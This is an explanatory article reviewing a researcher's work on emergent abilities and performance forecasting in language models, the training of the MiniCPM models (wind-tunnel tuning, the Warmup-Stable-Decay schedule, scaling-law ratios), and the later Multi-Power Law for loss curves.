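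This is better evidence for competition than the curve-fitting of 2023, because the team created the delay by changing the training data. But doubling the number of random answers from 3,000 to 6,000 hardly changed the model size at which addition appeared, which is surprising if the models were short of room to memorise. Huang and colleagues also tested only artificial arithmetic and did not check whether success rates followed the concave curve that the earlier hypothesis predicts.

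### Whether emergence is real

Hu's 2023 paper contributed to a debate over whether emergent abilities exist. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. Suppose one model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, and a larger model gets each digit right 90% of the time. If the digits are independent, the share of completely correct answers rises from 3% to 59%, although the share of correct digits has less than doubled. When the team instead counted the wrong tokens in GPT-3's arithmetic answers, the improvement looked gradual. They also found that two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

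Schaeffer and colleagues also blamed tests with too few questions to detect small success rates. Hu and colleagues agreed, but they objected to changing the score, because someone who wants a working program gains little from one that is mostly correct. Berti and colleagues similarly object that an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. Schaeffer and colleagues can reply that a forecaster can make a prediction with the smooth score and then convert it back to the original score. Hu's task law does almost exactly this, and it closely resembles a formula in Schaeffer's paper.

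The successful predictions mostly support Schaeffer's view. The accelerating tasks support it less well, but they don't show emergence in its original sense either. Schaeffer and colleagues defined emergent abilities as both sharp and unpredictable, while accelerated emergence is hard to predict but smooth. They also said they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

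*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) argues that some abilities emerge only when a model's pretraining loss falls below a threshold. Du's team, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua, trained more than 30 models and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 sets of questions, whatever their size. On four of the sets, which covered exams and mathematical word problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise.

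The threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on the exams with continuous scores. They also argued that a continuous score can improve without any learning. The Brier score, for example, measures error, so lower is better. On a four-option test, a model that always assigns all its probability to option A scores 1.5, while one that always spreads it equally scores 0.75, although neither does better than chance at picking the right answer.

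PassUntil cannot settle the matter for multiple-choice exams, where guessing succeeds too often, but it could be used on the word problems, which have open answers. Du and colleagues did not report continuous scores for the word problems, so Hu or Schaeffer could reply that models above the threshold were already succeeding a few times in every 100,000 attempts. The published evidence does not rule this out.

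The loss account can also fail when the training data changes. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Elhady and co-workers, who trained Llama 2 further on new languages, with or without some English. The two versions became almost equally good at predicting text in the new language, but their scores on some tests differed by up to seven points. Du and colleagues had compared models trained on a fixed body of text and warned that losses measured on different texts are not directly comparable.

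Later work found more signs of real jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. Berti and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Zhao and co-workers, who trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, differing only in their random starting points. Near the critical size, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between, and the probability of success rose smoothly with size. A researcher who trains only one model of each size could therefore see either a jump or a slope by chance. Hu's team had one model of each size per series, so chance might explain some of the bends in their curves.

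### Forecasting since 2025

Researchers have since tested forecasts of model performance on many more tasks, with mixed results. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite an earlier study by Lourie that found as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. They add that choosing the score carefully can reduce irregular scaling but not remove it.

Their experiments suggest that many forecasts fail because researchers have not tuned the small models well enough. They varied training settings, such as the learning rate, in models with 4 to 34 million parameters. No scaling law for loss was visible when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, but the law was accurate when they tried 256. Hu's team used the same maximum learning rate at every size, although they adjusted the amount of text processed at each step. Poor tuning of their smallest models would make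 growth look fastest at the bottom of the range, so it is an unlikely cause of accelerated emergence, but it could still have distorted the predictions.

Other researchers have stopped relying on a single formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to forecast from records of earlier training runs. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points of accuracy, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance developers are likely to reach with a given amount of computation, rather than the score of one particular model.

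Like PassUntil, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that weak models all score about zero on hard tasks. The researchers gave each model an expert's worked solution and measured how well the model predicted the steps, including how highly it ranked the expert's next token. The model doesn't have to generate any answers, so this takes far less computation than sampling up to 100,000 of them. The measure roughly halved the error of existing forecasts over an 18-fold range of computation, much larger than the 2.5-fold step in Hu's experiment. PassUntil has the advantage of measuring success itself, including solutions that no expert wrote down, but it needs a task that a program can check and a model that succeeds at least occasionally.

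## Training MiniCPM with ModelBest, and later work, 2024–2026

Hu had used small models in 2023 to forecast what a slightly larger one could do, and he used them again to decide how to train MiniCPM. The team announced the first MiniCPM models in a blog post on 1 February 2024 and published a paper in April with 25 authors, 13 from Tsinghua and 12 from ModelBest.

According to the paper's contribution statement, Hu led the project, took part in all of it and wrote the paper. He ran the scaling experiments with Yuge Tu and monitored the training of the main models. The paper lists Tu's affiliation as ModelBest, but on a personal homepage Tu mentions a research internship at the Tsinghua laboratory and thanks Hu for guidance. The company and the university group were evidently not strictly separate.

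At Tsinghua, Chaoqun He evaluated the models, Ganqu Cui trained them on human preferences, and Zheng Leng Thai built the tokenizer. At ModelBest, Jie Zhou, Jie Cai, Zhi Zheng and Zhongwu Zhai prepared the training text with Hu. Zhi Zheng and Yewei Fang, also of ModelBest, built a larger version that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Hu did not lead every MiniCPM series. Chongyi Wang of ModelBest and Yuan Yao of Tsinghua developed MiniCPM-V, which also handles images, and the Tsinghua University staff profile *Yuan Yao* credits Yao with leading that series.

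### Trial runs on very small models

Two settings matter especially in pretraining. The batch size is the amount of text a model processes between parameter updates, and the learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. Testing many combinations on a model with billions of parameters would cost too much, so Hu and colleagues tested them on much smaller models. They called these wind tunnel experiments, after the tests engineers run on model aircraft.

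The trials relied on Tensor Programs, a set of rules by Greg Yang and co-workers for adjusting a network's starting values and update sizes as it grows. Under these rules, the best settings for a small model should also suit a large one. The team searched for good settings with a 9-million-parameter model, testing each candidate on only ten training tokens per parameter. They then varied the learning rate in models with 40 million to 500 million parameters. The best value stayed near 0.01, and a simpler check at 2.1 billion parameters was consistent with this.

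To find the best batch size, they trained three models, the largest with 170 million parameters, at six batch sizes each. They looked for the batch that reached a given loss with the fewest tokens, and fitted the formula

$$B = \frac{1.21\times 10^9}{L^{6.24}},$$

where $B$ is the batch size in tokens and $L$ is the loss. This gives about 1.3 million tokens at a loss of 3 and 4 million at a loss of 2.5. The 2.4-billion-parameter model used 3.93 million.

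To use the formula, a developer needs to know the loss before the training that produces it. Hu and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested using a rough estimate from earlier runs. The estimate still has to be fairly accurate, because an error of 5% in the loss changes the recommended batch size by about a third.

### Warmup, stable, decay

Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining. When Hu's team began, most used a cosine schedule, in which the rate falls along a smooth curve and reaches its minimum at a step chosen in advance. In tests with a 36-million-parameter model, this worked best when training ended exactly as the rate reached its minimum. Stopping before that point or continuing long after it gave worse results, so a developer who later obtained more data or computing power had no good way to extend the run.

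Warmup-Stable-Decay (WSD) divides training into three phases. At step $s$, the learning rate is

$$\begin{cases} \eta s/W & \text{if } s<W,\\ \eta & \text{if } W\le s<T,\\ \eta f(s-T) & \text{if } T\le s\le S. \end{cases}$$

The learning rate climbs to its maximum, $\eta$, over the first $W$ steps, stays there until step $T$, and then follows a decreasing function $f$ until training ends at step $S$. For the released models, the team halved the rate about every 5,000 steps (20 billion tokens) during the decay.

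The loss falls slowly in the stable phase and then drops sharply in the decay, ending equal to or slightly below the loss of the best cosine run. Hu and colleagues tried decays of different lengths, starting after 40, 60 and 80 tokens per parameter. Each time, a decay lasting 10% of the total tokens was enough for the full benefit, while 2.5% was too short.

The team's measurements suggest why such a short decay can be enough. In the stable phase, the parameters changed a lot at each step, but the loss barely moved. Once the decay began, the changes became smaller, successive updates mostly pointed in a consistent direction, and the loss fell faster. One interpretation is that the model makes much of its progress in the stable phase but keeps overshooting, so the decay only has to let it settle. The team did not prove this, and the 10% figure comes from experiments.

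The stable phase has no fixed end, so a developer can save the model at any point, run the decay phase on a copy and continue training the original. The team used models saved during the stable phase to build the version that uses only some of its parameters at a time and another that could read 128,000 tokens at once.

### 192 tokens per parameter

WSD also reduced the compute needed to measure scaling laws. A researcher might want to know the final loss of a model with $N$ parameters after training on $10N, 20N, \dots, 60N$ tokens, each followed by a 10% decay. Six separate runs would take $11N + 22N + \dots + 66N = 231N$ tokens. With WSD, one stable run of $60N$ tokens and six decays totaling $21N$ would take $81N$.

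Hu and Tu did this for six model sizes between 40 million and 2 billion parameters. The team then fitted

$$L(N,D) = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta} + L_0,$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens. On average across five sets of test text, $\alpha$ was 0.29 and $\beta$ was 0.23.

Training takes about $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations. To find the best use of a fixed budget, the researchers substituted $D = C/6N$ into the law and looked for the lowest loss. With their averaged coefficients, the result is roughly

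$$\frac{D}{N} = 100\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{0.10}.$$

They reported an average of 192 tokens per parameter. The 2022 Chinchilla study, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, had recommended about 20.

The main text of the paper doesn't give units for this formula, but $N$ and $D$ must be in billions. If they were ordinary counts, the formula would recommend more than 12,000 tokens per parameter at a budget of about $4\times10^{21}$ operations. With $N$ and $D$ in billions, it recommends 192 at that budget, which is enough to train a model with 1.9 billion parameters on 360 billion tokens. With the Chinchilla ratio, the same budget would train a model three times as large on a third as much text. The formula's recommended ratio rises by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in budget.

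The evidence for such a high ratio is weak. None of the models in the scaling experiment trained on more than 66 tokens per parameter, so the recommended ratio is nearly three times the highest the team measured. The team also noted that the curve fitted poorly at the end of training for two of the six models, and they did not train a large model to check the law.

For comparison, Hu and his coauthors read losses off a published graph for Meta's Llama 2 models, drew straight lines to estimate what WSD would have achieved, and arrived at 70 to 100 tokens per parameter. They called this estimate rough and said it was closer to their own ratio of 192 than to Chinchilla's 20. That is true proportionally, but the estimate is still only about half of theirs. It is better evidence that 20 was too low for newer models than that 192 was correct.

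No one seems to have published an attempt to repeat the measurement. Developers now routinely train on far more than 192 tokens per parameter. Hu's team trained its own 2.4-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, about 460 per parameter, and *MiniCPM4* (2025) reports about 1,000 per parameter for an 8-billion-parameter model. These ratios don't confirm the measurement, because it can be worth training a small model well past the point that makes best use of the training budget. The developer pays for training once, while users pay every time they run the model. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, a 36-million-parameter model matched one with 170 million after about four times the training computation, and then needed about a fifth as much computation to run.

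### Better data at the end

Since the loss falls fastest in the decay phase, Hu and colleagues guessed that this was the best time to train a model on their best data. They used plentiful, ordinary text in the stable phase, then added higher-quality text, conversations, and exercises such as programming problems and school questions in the decay phase. To test this, they fine-tuned models that had received the added data and models that had seen only ordinary pretraining text, then compared the two.

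| Model and decay data | Further fine-tuning | Chinese exams (C-Eval) | English exams (MMLU) | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 billion, ordinary | 4 billion tokens | 40.0 | 44.6 | 27.7 | 5.1 |
| 2.4 billion, enriched | 4 billion tokens | 52.6 | 50.9 | 42.3 | 5.4 |
| 1.2 billion, ordinary | 6 billion tokens | 40.9 | 47.9 | 34.2 | 7.9 |
| 1.2 billion, ordinary | 12 billion tokens | 41.2 | 47.9 | 34.4 | 7.3 |
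| 1.2 billion, enriched | 6 billion tokens | 49.1 | 49.6 | 31.8 | 10.5 |

Doubling the fine-tuning of the smaller model made almost no difference, so the improvement in most scores did not come simply from training on more examples of the right kind. The timing of those examples seems to matter. The larger model gained a lot on GSM8K, but the smaller model's score fell slightly. The enriched mixture also contained school textbooks and questions, so some of the gain on exams may come from training on similar material. The team changed several kinds of data at once, so it is impossible to tell which of them helped.

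### How good the 2024 models were

MiniCPM-2.4B averaged 52.33 across 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Mistral-7B, a well-regarded French model with about three times as many parameters, averaged 48.97, and Google's Gemma-7B averaged 52.22. MiniCPM's lead over Mistral came mainly from arithmetic, programming and Chinese. Mistral scored higher on English exam questions (62.7 to 53.5), common sense and difficult reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggested that reasoning may depend more on model size than knowledge does.

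The comparison also favoured MiniCPM because the Mistral model had not been fine-tuned. The scores for the 1.2-billion-parameter MiniCPM match those of the fine-tuned version in the data experiment, and the larger model's scores probably come from a fine-tuned version too. When the team compared chat versions, MiniCPM averaged 51.60 and Mistral's improved chat model 50.91. That reduced MiniCPM's lead from more than three points to less than one, which is still a good result for a model a third of the size.

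The team also compressed the 2.4-billion-parameter model to 2 gigabytes and ran it on phones. An iPhone 15 Pro produced 18 tokens (roughly a dozen words) a second, and the fastest Android phone they tried produced 6.5 tokens a second.

Small models have since improved a great deal. The half-billion-parameter version of MiniCPM4 scored 55.6 on MMLU and 52.1 on GSM8K in 2025, close to what the 2.4-billion-parameter model had scored the year before. The teams used different testing software, so small differences between the two models' scores mean little.

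### MiniCPM after Hu's paper

MiniCPM4 came out in June 2025 in versions with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The larger one averaged 81.1 on eight tests after training on 8 trillion tokens, against 80.6 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which was trained on 36 trillion. The team credited Hu's 2024 paper for WSD and for the method of using small models to search for settings. They changed how the method judged the small runs, because loss on general text had proved a poor guide to task performance. They instead used loss on a special collection of test material, whose relation to task scores they had already measured. Hu had done something similar in 2023, when he estimated success on very hard questions from the loss on a reference answer.

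*MiniCPM-SALA* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that can process up to a million tokens at once. Its developers used the main advantage of WSD by starting from a copy of MiniCPM4 saved at the end of its stable phase, after 7 trillion tokens. They replaced three quarters of its attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, with a kind that needs less computation. They then continued training with a stable phase and a decay. The conversion took about 2 trillion tokens, a quarter of what a comparable model would have needed if trained from scratch.

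By June 2026 OpenBMB had released MiniCPM5-1B, the first model of the next series, whose training again had stable and decay phases. It has 1.08 billion parameters, 37% of them in the word-embedding tables, and can answer directly or reason at length first. The MiniCPM-V line, which reads images, had reached version 4.6, according to a developer's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The title pages of MiniCPM4 and MiniCPM-SALA credit the "MiniCPM Team", and OpenBMB's page for MiniCPM5 names no individual authors. The citations in MiniCPM4 show that Hu's methods were still in use, but not that he worked on the later models.

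### A law for the whole loss curve

Hu's team had arrived at WSD by experiment, without a theory of which schedule was best. In *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, Luo, Wen and colleagues proposed a formula that predicts the loss at every step from the learning rates used so far. Hu was the third of eight authors on the paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

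The formula is

$$L(t) = L_0 + A\left(S_1(t)+S_W\right)^{-\alpha} - B\sum_{k=1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\left[1-\left(1+C\eta_k^{-\gamma}S_k(t)\right)^{-\beta}\right].$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$ after the warmup, $S_k(t)$ is the sum of the learning rates from step $k$ to step $t$, and $S_W$ is the sum during the warmup. Researchers fit the other seven constants to data.

The first two terms give the loss the model would reach if the learning rate never changed. The remaining term subtracts an amount for each reduction in the rate, in proportion to the reduction's size. The expression in square brackets starts near zero and approaches one, so each reduction takes time to have its full effect. Keeping the rate high lowers the first two terms, but reducing it too late leaves too little time for the reductions to take full effect, which fits the earlier finding that a decay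 of 2.5% was too short.

Luo and colleagues fitted the law to three training runs for each model size, one with a constant learning rate, one with a cosine schedule and one with a single sudden drop. They then predicted the loss for schedules they had not used in the fit, including WSD and runs three times as long. For models with 25 million to 400 million parameters, the average error was between 0.004 and 0.005. The predictions were very close, but the error was larger than the change of about 0.001 from repeating a run with a different random starting point.

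They then searched by computer for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. The result stays constant and then decays, much like WSD, although none of the three fitted runs had used WSD. In real training, this schedule reached a loss more than 0.02 lower than cosine and slightly lower than the best versions of WSD they could find. Scores also improved on five of six language tasks. The largest gain was on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.7%.

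This independent evidence supports the shape of WSD well, but the 10% rule less so. In the comparison using a 400-million-parameter model, the best decay for ordinary WSD took about 6,000 of 24,000 steps, or a quarter of training. The run used only about 30 tokens per parameter, fewer than in Hu's original tests, so the best proportion may depend on the length of training. The law became less accurate at higher learning rates. It also leaves out model size, so researchers must fit it again for each model and cannot use it to check the 192-to-1 ratio. The largest model the team trained had 1 billion parameters, though the law also closely fitted the published loss curve of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion.

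Other developers have adopted similar schedules. Luo and colleagues cite recent open models, including one from the OLMo project, that keep the learning rate steady or lower it slowly before a rapid decay. This is not all due to Hu, since a 2022 study had already used a related pattern and the MiniCPM paper noted that DeepSeek's schedule closely resembled its own. Researchers also don't agree that WSD is best, and some favour lowering the rate in a straight line to zero. At least one outside project, *Puro-2B* (2026), has adapted the Multi-Power Law to diagnose problems with learning-rate schedules. It aimed to train a small model on consumer graphics cards for under $5,090.

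### ByteDance and Hu's latest known position

Hu's name also appears on *Seed1.5-Thinking*, a report dated 10 April 2025 from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The report describes a model that uses 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters to process each token. ByteDance trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and programming. The model scored 86.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students.

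The report lists a few core contributors and many others. Hu is among the others, with an asterisk that marks people who had left the team by then. The report does not state his role or when he was involved, so he may have been an employee, an intern or an outside collaborator. The csauthors list of his publications includes the report.

The Multi-Power Law paper of March 2025 gives Hu's latest dated affiliation, Tsinghua's computer science department. At the end of that year, his homepage still described him as a fourth-year student. A later, undated profile describes him as a final-year student working on pretraining, reinforcement learning and world models, which are systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change.
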